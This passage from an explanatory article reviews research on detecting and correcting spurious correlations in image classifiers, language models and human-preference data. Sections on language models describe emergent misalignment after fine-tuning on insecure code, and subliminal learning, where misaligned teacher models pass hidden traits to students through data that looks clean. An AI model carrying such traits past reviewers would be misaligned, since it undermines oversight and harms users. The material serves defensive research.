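Lee and colleagues also used the program themselves on ImageNet and described 31 faults. For example, the network recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed all those on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the harder pictures from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

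### Revise, then check again

Reveal to Revise combines the search for a fault, its correction and a new test in one cycle. In the 2025 version, Pahde and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Software groups pictures or neural features by how the model uses them, and people decide whether the unusual groups are valid or spurious.
2. Developers fit a concept vector to a few confirmed examples of the spurious pattern.
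3. They retrain or edit the model so that it responds less to this vector.
4. They test the model again, and repeat the cycle if necessary.

The 2025 version reduces the work of labelling. Software ranks all the pictures by how strongly the model's activity on each one points along the concept vector, and a person checks those at the top and corrects their labels. The corrected labels produce a better vector, which gives a better ranking. This process found rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays that earlier labelling had missed. The software can also mark where the pattern lies in each picture, which provides the masks for a region penalty.

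One way to do the third step is to subtract the pattern while the model is running. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a formula that is equivalent to:

a′ = a − (v · (a − z)) v

Here, a is a picture's activity in one layer, v is the concept vector with length 1, and z is the average activity for pictures without the pattern. Suppose the layer has two units, with v = (0.6, 0.8), z = (1, 3) and a = (6, 8). The difference a − z is (5, 5), which extends 7 units along v. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from a gives a′ = (1.8, 2.4). The picture's activity along v now equals the average for pictures without the pattern, and its activity at right angles to v is unchanged.

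To test the corrections, Pahde and colleagues inserted their own faults, such as a black circle in skin images and a timestamp in gut images. They measured accuracy on clean images and on a test set with the fault inserted in every category. A model that relies on the timestamp does badly on the second set. All the corrections improved accuracy on that set, and the researchers report that accuracy on clean images stayed high.

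In the first step, an unusual group may reflect a valid medical sign that the model seldom uses. A fault that affects many pictures, however, may not look unusual. The inserted timestamps did not always stand out as outliers.

The researchers also warn of "collateral damage" to valid patterns. A network may represent the colours that indicate a dangerous mole much like natural differences in skin tone, so subtracting one could remove part of the other. A newer variant applies the subtraction only when a picture seems to contain the fault. Even a perfectly fitted vector can do harm when there are many categories, because the basic method removes the pattern from all of them. For example, removing "flowers" to correct the monarch butterfly category would also remove a core pattern for daisies.

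### "Never focus on the color"

A mask can mark regions for a network to ignore, but it can't exclude a property such as colour, which covers the same area as the object. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) showed this with coloured digits. A network classified 100% of the training pictures correctly but only 23% of the test pictures, where the colours no longer matched the digits. Its explanation maps still highlighted the digit, so a reviewer would have had no region to mask.

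They then made computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In one category, every scene contained a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube was always grey in training but could be any colour in the test. They compared an ordinary network with a two-part one. The first part lists each object's shape, size, material, colour and position in a table, and the second part uses the table to choose the category. This lets a reviewer correct the two-part network's use of a column, such as colour, instead of its use of an area of the picture.

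| Network and correction | Three categories | Seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network, corrected with masks | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Two-part network | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Two-part network, corrected with rules | 91.3% | 95.0% |

Each of these networks scored at least 96% on held-out scenes that had the same fault as the training set. Masks made almost no difference with three categories but helped somewhat with seven. The rules did better, but they included the true definition of every category, which a reviewer of real photographs usually couldn't provide.

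Stammer and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, a single rule that grey should never matter. Accuracy on the category with the grey cubes rose from 53.0% to 83.6%, but accuracy over all three categories rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. If the categories had equal numbers of test scenes, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Results varied a lot between runs, so the exact size of this fall is uncertain. Still, a correction can help one group and harm others even when the reviewer is right that the pattern is spurious.

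### What works with only eight counterexamples?

In medicine, the pictures that break a spurious pattern can be very rare. Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under these conditions, using nine data sets from five sources: synthetic squares, two tasks with CelebA faces, tissue slides from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. Except for the follicles, each data set had 800 pictures for training and 200 for choosing settings. Each rare group, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark when most smiling faces had a bold one, had only eight pictures for training and two for choosing settings.

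The table averages their results over the nine data sets.

| Correction | What it needs from people | Worst-group accuracy | Data sets where this rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 22% | |
| Retraining the last layer on equal groups | Group labels for some pictures | 36% | 8 |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all pictures | 48% | 8 |
| Subtracting a concept vector | Examples with and without the pattern | 48% | 9 |
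| Penalising response to a concept vector | Examples with and without the pattern | 61% | 9 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | A category for each altered picture | 63% | 8 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation alters each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then says whether the category has really changed. If the network now answers "smiling" only because a watermark is bolder, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling", and the method adds the altered picture to the training set with that label. The teacher only has to label pictures correctly and doesn't need to name the spurious pattern.

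This method had the best average accuracy across groups in six of the nine data sets, but there are reasons for caution. Bender helped to develop it. The teacher was another network, trained on balanced data, so the study doesn't show how well tired or uncertain experts would do. With four altered pictures for every original, most of the data sets had 4,000 to check, which would take a person more than five and a half hours even at five seconds each. The study also put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage, because it normally uses fresh pictures but here had to reuse ones the network had mostly memorised.

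None of the five methods performed best in every test. On one version of the tissue slides, counterfactual knowledge distillation lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. On one of the smiling tasks, Group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%, and all the other methods raised it.

The results in the table also depend on correct group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis, the method that had sorted the horse maps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine data sets, and usually had to draw the boundaries between clusters by hand. In one set of tissue slides, the software grouped pictures by a black bar instead of by the hospital's colour tint. With the labels they obtained, worst-group accuracy for the concept-vector penalty averaged 48% on the five data sets, compared with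 58% with correct labels.

Choosing the settings was an even more basic problem. With only two pictures of a rare group to check, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A correction that guesses at random has a 25% chance of getting both right. If developers try 20 such corrections and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%. In one blond-hair task, subtracting the concept vector in the first layer scored best in the check, but subtracting it in the sixth would have worked best on the test pictures.

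More pictures of the rare groups would therefore help with all of these methods. In the earlier work on training a model twice, 119 pictures with marked backgrounds were enough to choose good settings for Waterbirds. A reviewer who has already identified the spurious pattern knows what to look for, and may help more by finding another hundred such pictures than by trying another correction method.

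## How does the review work on language models and their training data?

Patterns in text are often harder to isolate than patterns in images. A reviewer who suspects a watermark can cut it out of one picture and paste it into another. In text, a display can highlight a single word such as "amazing", but not flattery or a political slant, which runs through a whole passage. Reviewers also have far more patterns to read, because the software that breaks a language model's activity into readable patterns can produce a million for a single layer.

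A language model's outputs are also open-ended, so developers can't list every possible mistake as they can for a fruit classifier that only answers "apple" or "lemon". A pattern the model learned from one kind of text may appear when it writes about a different subject. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known case. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on computer code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history and personal advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and a reviewer who tested only the model's code would have missed it.

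### Splitting activity into readable features

Single units inside a language model are rarely readable, because one unit tends to respond to several unrelated things. Reviewers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of numbers in one part of the model as it processes one token (a word or piece of a word). Each v is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. The constant b is the same for every token, and ε is what the features don't capture. Training keeps both the size of ε and the sum of the f values small.

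The second of these pushes most features to zero. Suppose x is (1.6, 1.2), b is zero, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder could reproduce x with 1.6 of the first and 1.2 of the second, a total of 2.8. It could also reproduce x with 2 of the third alone, a total of 2, so training favours the single feature.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, 64 for every number in x. With three autoencoders for each of six layers, the total was about 590,000. The leftover ε, which a reviewer can't read, still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in activity.

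A feature has no name at first. The reviewer sees the passages in a large collection of text that activate it most, and the tokens that become more or less likely when someone switches it off. The reviewer then has to work out what the examples have in common, as with the neural features of image models.

### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues used these features to correct a classifier with a method called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). Their training set contained only short professional biographies of male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1. This is the two-task problem again, because the labels fit "nurse" and "woman" equally well and the training set doesn't show which one the developer wants.

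To find the features that mattered, they measured the effect of switching each one off:

effect = m(feature set to zero) − m(feature left alone)

The quantity m is the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 without the feature, m rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the effect is about 0.4. Measuring each feature's effect separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients and kept the features whose estimated effects were large.

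This left 67 features to review. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and switched those 55 off. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
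| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender would match it about 50% of the time. The retraining in the third row used the same one-sided biographies as before, but the classifier did not go back to relying on gender.

The reviewers' judgement also worked at least as well as choosing features with balanced data, which a developer in this position lacks. When the researchers used the balanced set to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and switched those off instead, accuracy on profession was the same, at 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.9%.

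However, the reviewers were the researchers themselves, who had built the fault and knew that it was gender. The task also had only two answers, and the model was tiny. *Sparse Feature Circuits* proposes SHIFT for signals that nobody knows in advance, which is a harder job than the one it tested.

A successor, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), repeated the biography task on three language models with a different way of ranking features. Accuracy on profession was similar to SHIFT's or slightly better. People still picked out the gender features by hand.

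### Does the label fit the feature?

When there are hundreds of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model write the labels. The model reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly and describes them in a few words. A second language model uses that description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the label's score is the share of predictions that are correct.

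A good label score is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the label scores were similar to those for properly trained models. *SAEBench* (2025) also found only slightly higher label scores for a trained model than for a random one, but the trained model did much better on most tests that used known categories. Features of trained models seem to hold more information, but label scores mostly don't reflect it.

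A label can also describe a feature's top examples correctly but fail to predict how the feature responds to other text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to a feature's top examples, then checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 responded to half the new passages or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. In a blinded check, people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it, so the new passages were mostly fair tests.

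These 82 features are only 6% of the total, but the sample was favourable. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and excluded nearly four-fifths of them because they were rare or did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. A reviewer who switches off a feature labelled "mentions of women" may therefore leave the model able to detect many such mentions through other features.

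*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) raises the problem that chance also produces misleading features. If someone tests 32,768 features for a link with gender and accepts any result that would occur by luck no more than 5% of the time, about 1,600 features will pass even if none is linked to it.

Researchers have tried to measure the quality of autoencoders by automating SHIFT. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) proposed a test in which software switches off the features most associated with a known spurious attribute, with the option of having a language model judge the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited a version of this test that is now part of a standard suite. When the software switched off 500 features, the score fell as the autoencoder received more training, as if training made it worse.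 On artificial data where the true features were known, worse autoencoders scored higher when the software switched off many features. Marks and colleagues' results don't depend on this test, but a reviewer shouldn't use it to choose an autoencoder.

### Suppressing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts while the model is still learning, whereas SHIFT corrects a finished classifier. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialized data set. CAFT removes chosen directions from the model's activity throughout this training, so the model can't lower its error by using them. The directions come from principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, and the unwanted ones must be labelled before fine-tuning starts.

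The insecure code is a good test because the code alone doesn't cause the harm. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as teaching material, the model did not become broadly misaligned. The original examples apparently implied a malicious author as well as showing a programming task. A successful correction should teach the model the task, including the flaws, without the malice.

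Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared published results for CAFT with their own method, GRASP:

| Training method | How it finds the unwanted direction | Misaligned answers to general questions | Flawed code on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | Labelled concepts | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | Labelled concepts | 2.4% | 87.3% |
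| GRASP | Largest change in the weights | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The third column leaves out incoherent answers. With those included, 59.1% of the ordinary model's answers counted as misaligned.

GRASP needs no labels. Developers first fine-tune the model in the usual way and find the single pattern, uvᵀ, that accounts for most of the change in each weight matrix. They then discard that model and start again, subtracting the pattern from every proposed update g:

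g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The term ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how far the update points along the pattern. The method relies on all the examples sharing the malicious author, while the task covers many kinds of security flaw. The malicious author should therefore produce the largest consistent change.

GRASP is a serious challenge to the view that someone has to recognize the spurious pattern, but it works only when the strongest feature the examples share is unwanted. If a company fine-tunes a model to write in a formal tone, all the examples share that tone, and GRASP would probably suppress it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers can inspect the directions and make "a domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove them.

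They also tried GRASP on financial advice from Reddit, in which 70% of the documents leaned to the political right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, the model's financial advice scored 0.99 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning. But the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so a developer who wanted good advice would have done better not to use this data.

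Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) instead automated the choice of features in *BLOCK-EM*. They compared an aligned model with a misaligned one on 44 prompts to find the features whose activity differed most. They then increased each feature's activity in the aligned model and reduced it in the misaligned one, and kept 20 features that could both cause and reduce misalignment. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. On average across six kinds of training data, misaligned answers fell by 93%, while performance on the training task fell by about 4%.

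People still influenced this choice through the prompts and the instructions to the judging model, which defined what counted as misaligned. With longer training, misalignment returned even under strong penalties, and the evidence suggests that the model had begun using other features in the same or earlier layers to the same effect. Similarly, when researchers blocked one cue, the knee X-ray models picked up another.

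Blocking a larger set of directions may help. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small group of directions throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment entirely. Removing an equally large random group left misalignment at 27.5%, so the effect depended on which directions the researchers removed.

### What people reward in an assistant

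Spurious patterns can also enter through human choices. To train an assistant, companies show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the assistant then learns to write answers that this model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers with bullet points, the assistant may learn to use bullet points even when they don't help.

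Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, turned such choices into a short list that a person can read:

1. Software converts both answers to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder with 32 features learns to describe these differences, using about four features for each pair.
3. A language model names each feature after reading five pairs. Another applies the name to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the name only if the results match the feature's activity.
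4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people prefer an answer, after allowing for length.

They applied this to seven data sets. The table gives some results for three of them: LMArena, a public website where people compare models; HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected; and Community Alignment, which covers questions about values.

| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in how often people prefer it |
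|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

To investigate the dislike of refusals on the list, the researchers read the pairs with the highest values. They found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. The dislike might have been reasonable if the models had been refusing harmless requests. The researchers swapped the "better" and "worse" labels on the 1,000 strongest examples and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores stayed within the margin of error. It still chose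 wrongly in more than half the safety cases, so swapping the labels only partly solved the problem.

The pairs showed that sustainability was irrelevant to the conversations, so people had good reason to prefer the other answer. The figure for sustainability could be misread as hostility to environmental concerns, but 75% of these people described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn from their choices to mark down sustainability even where it matters. Swapping the labels would teach the opposite fault, so a better remedy would be to add conversations in which the topic is relevant.

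The lists are short enough for careful review. Across five data sets, 47 features significantly predicted people's choices. Three outside machine-learning researchers found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful. In a separate check, 60.4% of the reasons people wrote for their choices matched at least one feature active in the pair they were choosing between. For randomly chosen inactive features, the figure was 33.3%.

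A short list of features also leaves things out. Using the features to identify the preferred answer in a pair scored 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model and 0.5 for guessing. Some of the gap between the features and the reward model may come from patterns that a model would learn but a reviewer would never see. The choice of autoencoder also matters. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found safety-related features in HH-RLHF with its own design, while an existing design produced features such as "specific bicycle components". A later project, *From Weights to Words* (2026), aims to describe in plain language what a preference model has inferred and make it editable.

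### Owls in lists of numbers

Reviewing data this way works only if a reader can recognise the unwanted pattern. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students in the 2025 study named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

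Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can do this too. Their teacher model rewrote sentences unrelated to animals, and software discarded any version that changed the meaning. A student model trained on rewrites from a teacher that loved dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's rewrites. The effect was almost as large, at 18.1 points, when every sentence insulted dolphins. A reviewer reading those sentences would expect the student to like dolphins less.

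The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and language models rather than people checked the rewrites. The teacher and student were also copies of the same small model.

One proposed explanation is that a model's weights link things people would consider unrelated, so making certain numbers more likely also makes "owl" slightly more likely. Such links would be specific to a model and its copies, and a human reading the data would find no sign of them.

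Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap and common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the correction BA can be, and α sets its strength. In the models Nief and colleagues tested, the effect generally grew with the rank up to a point and then shrank, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% without a system prompt. The figure before training was 8.9%.

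These results make accidental transmission less likely, but many developers use LoRA. The effect also appears reliably in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

Other work from 2026 suggests that traits can reach a student model through more than text written by a teacher. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can pass through the scores a judging model gives to a student's answers, but detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites evidence that choosing which existing data to train on can also transmit a trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student became the teacher of the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

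Since reading the data doesn't help here, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Reviewers can also examine the student model. Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, a single direction in the learned correction accounted for most of the effect, so the trait leaves a trace in the weights even when the text looks clean. Tests of the student's behaviour should use the system prompt from its training, because without a system prompt the wolf-loving student would have looked almost normal.

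## Can an AI system make the judgement instead of a person?

Reviewers of language models already use other language models to name features and check rewritten sentences, so an AI system might be able to do the whole review. It would have to find candidate patterns, test whether the model relies on them, and decide which ones are unacceptable. Software now does the first two with little human help. It can also do the third, but its decisions depend heavily on what people have told it about the task.

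Dammu and Shah (2023) wrote in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* that no trustworthy program could yet separate causal patterns from spurious ones in images, and that every existing method relied on human knowledge in some form. Their own software flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the pictures in each test set as possible cases of a spurious pattern, and many were repeats of the same few patterns. A developer then had to confirm these cases, because "human judgment and domain knowledge are vital" for that step.

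### How far is each job automated?

Finding candidate spurious correlations is the easiest job to automate. In *SPELUNKA* (2026), one AI model captions every picture and another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings from the captions. Software merges words with the same meaning, such as "tv" and "television". It then looks for unexpected links between these items and a vision-language model's answers, so nobody has to list the groups in advance.

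Testing whether a model relies on a feature requires access to that model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that screens résumés. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the program's score depends on it. Software can test this by changing the gender in the résumé and measuring the score again.

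Some systems judge features by a fixed definition. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), a feature is spurious if the model relies on it but it rarely appears with the category in an unbiased environment. This needs no human annotation, but someone has to decide which environment is unbiased. If they chose a shop that sells only red apples, relying on red to recognise apples would not count as spurious. Other systems use a general-purpose model to make the judgement. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to classify concepts as relevant or irrelevant to what a vision model was doing. It gives water in pictures of ships as an example of a spurious concept.

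One verdict per concept may not be enough, because the same cue can be acceptable in one case and spurious in another. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined multiple-choice medical questions with pictures, where a chest tube can reveal the answer to one question and be the subject of another. They therefore treated automatic detections as candidate shortcuts and tested some by removing the cue and measuring the change in accuracy. For example, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points when the correct answer was no longer noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Human reviewers then checked a sample of the edits and judged 142 of 150 rewritten answer sets medically valid. Medical devices were harder to classify, with 9 confirmed shortcuts and 48 borderline cases.

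### Rules written by a language model

The most complete attempt to do without people is a program for text classifiers, which Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe in *UNMASK*. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels, along with a definition of the task, and proposes spurious patterns. It writes each as a short rule that a computer can run, such as "the second sentence contains 'no', 'not' or 'never'".
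2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and software merges duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps rules that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. The ten with the best scores go forward.
4. Software checks whether the classifier chooses the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label without being told what it should be.

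The third step uses an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the label with the pattern) / (odds of the label without it)

If 60 of 100 sentence pairs with a negation are contradictions, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5. If 30 of 100 pairs without a negation are contradictions, the odds are 30/70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is then 1.5/0.43, or about 3.5. A rule needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5.

The last step measures reliance as the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

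Δp = p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text)

A rule passes if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava first tried this on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the filters reduced them to ten. The tests confirmed that BERT, a small language model from 2018, relied on nine of these and that a similar model, RoBERTa, relied on six. The strongest was word overlap. Both models were more likely to decide that the second sentence followed from the first if the two shared several words. The full run cost less than $10 in fees.

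The rule that failed for both models looked for "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It had the highest odds ratio of any rule, at 10.01. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. This is true, but the rule is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the rules that passed. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the 27 pairs of texts tested for this rule were too few to detect an effect reliably, so the program may have overlooked a pattern that BERT does use.

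One person also checked 100 of the rewritten texts and found that 94 had kept their correct label. The rewriting therefore seems good enough for measuring reliance on a pattern, though the test can't show whether that reliance is wrong.

### Is "idiot" a spurious sign of toxicity?

The second task was detecting toxic comments in CivilComments, a collection of online comments. Without being given any labels for these groups, the program found the familiar fault of relying on mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation. Its ten rules included terms for six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". For some of the rules, the table shows how much rewriting changed BERT's probability of "toxic".

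| Pattern removed | Change in probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 points |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 points |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 points |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 points |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 points |
| Interjections | −24.3 points |

Each figure is an upper limit on that pattern's own effect, because one rewrite often removed several patterns together.

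Most people would agree that a religious keyword is a bad reason to call a comment toxic, but an insult is good evidence of toxicity. GPT-4o probably proposed insults as spurious patterns because the prompt defined a spurious pattern as one that is "not logically necessary for the classification". A comment can be toxic without the word "idiot", so insults meet that definition. But so does almost any good evidence, since few signs are present in every case. Singla and Feizi's first definition had the same flaw, which is why crowd workers marked a dog's legs as spurious.

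Ravuru and Srivastava suggest a better criterion in discussing film reviews. The program had proposed words such as "terrible" and "excellent" as spurious signs of a negative or positive review. None of the 13 rules they could test had a significant effect on BERT. They say they expected this, since such words correlate with the label "because they are what the task measures". The same could be said of insults and toxicity, so by this reasoning insults are a core pattern.

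There is still a case for listing insults as spurious, as the program did. The rewritten comments were meant to stay toxic, and the human audit found that 49 of 50 did. If BERT's probability of "toxic" falls by up to 67 points on a comment that is still toxic, BERT relies too heavily on a few words and will miss abuse that avoids them. It may also flag harmless comments such as "I felt like such an idiot". Insults are probably best described as a core pattern that BERT overuses, but the program can only list a pattern as spurious or leave it out.

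This matters because the program uses the same rules to correct the classifier. It groups the comments by label and by whether each pattern is present, takes equal numbers from every group, and retrains the last layer. The retraining set then has equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments containing religious keywords, so those keywords no longer help to predict toxicity, as intended. But the same step also trains the classifier to treat "idiot" as giving no information about toxicity.

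Even so, this correction worked well on the usual measure. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the test comments into 16 groups, toxic and non-toxic for each of the eight identities. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The published result for the same method with hand-labelled groups is 70.1%, which is about equal because the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. However, the 16 groups are based on identity, so this measure could easily miss any damage to the detection of insults.

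Another correction, called product of experts, trains a simple model to predict toxicity from the listed patterns alone, so that the main model learns mainly from what those patterns don't predict. Ravuru and Srivastava compared the program's list with three lists made by simpler methods. With the program's list, BERT wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic comments but missed more toxic ones. For all eight identities, its accuracy was 0.1 to 6.1 points higher on non-toxic comments and 0.9 to 5.9 points lower on toxic comments.

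The insult rule probably didn't cause this, because one of the rival lists consisted entirely of insults. Ravuru and Srivastava think the program's list made BERT pay less attention to identity terms, which also appear in abuse directed at those groups. The comparison is also only with other corrections. The original classifier was least accurate on toxic comments that mentioned Christians, at about 59%. The program's list raised this to 67.3%, and the list of insults raised it to 69.3%. Whoever runs the website has to decide whether missing abuse is worse than deleting harmless comments.

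A person reading the ten rules could have questioned the insult rule within seconds. The obvious next experiment is to drop that rule and retrain, but the published comparison instead drops the interjection rule, which had failed a stricter test of reliance. Dropping the interjection rule raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points.

Similar doubts arise with RewardBench2, a set of questions with better and worse answers for testing reward models. The program listed refusing a request for personal information as a spurious sign of a good answer, although the refusal may be what makes the answer good. It also listed the names of the Harry Potter houses. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to noise in the labels, but if a question asked for one of the houses, those names would be correct.

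### An AI critic for attribution maps

Giving the AI system a description of what *should* matter may prevent such mistakes. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, a CVPR paper by Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, does this for image classifiers. Domain experts write a short description of each category. Software makes attribution maps and groups the marked pixels into areas by position. GPT-4o then examines the picture, the areas and the description, and writes an explanation of whether each area is relevant. A second step turns the explanation into a yes-or-no verdict, guided by examples of human judgements. Developers then retrain the classifier with a penalty for using the rejected areas, as in "right for the right reasons".

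In one test, half of the healthy knees in a set of X-rays had a letter tag at the edge of the picture, but only 2.5% of the arthritic knees did. The researchers tried three models as the critic:

| Critic | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

The improvement between models is large, and all three are now old. But verdict accuracy here is only the share of rejected areas that contained part of a tag. GPT-5's score of 100% therefore means that it raised no false alarms, though it may have missed some tags.

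The task was also fairly easy, because a letter at the edge of an X-ray is clearly not part of a knee. Koebler and colleagues say the critic could not identify which parts of the knee were relevant, and they had not intended it to. On skin pictures, it rejected everything outside the growth, including coloured bandages, shadows and reflections. That rule would also reject sun damage on the surrounding skin, which may be a useful sign of melanoma.

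Eighteen people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging agreed with 88% of the critic's choices of irrelevant areas. Doctors might have agreed less on the skin pictures. Koebler and colleagues also acknowledge that experts sometimes can't put what they know into words, and that core and spurious patterns can occupy the same area, as the shape and colour of an apple do.

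With the critic, people don't have to mark thousands of pictures, but a person still has to describe the task. A person also has to do this for the chest X-ray system by Fel and colleagues, whose written instructions already named chest drains and image borders as spurious. That system reached the highest worst-group accuracy possible in its test.

### Laughter in the applause

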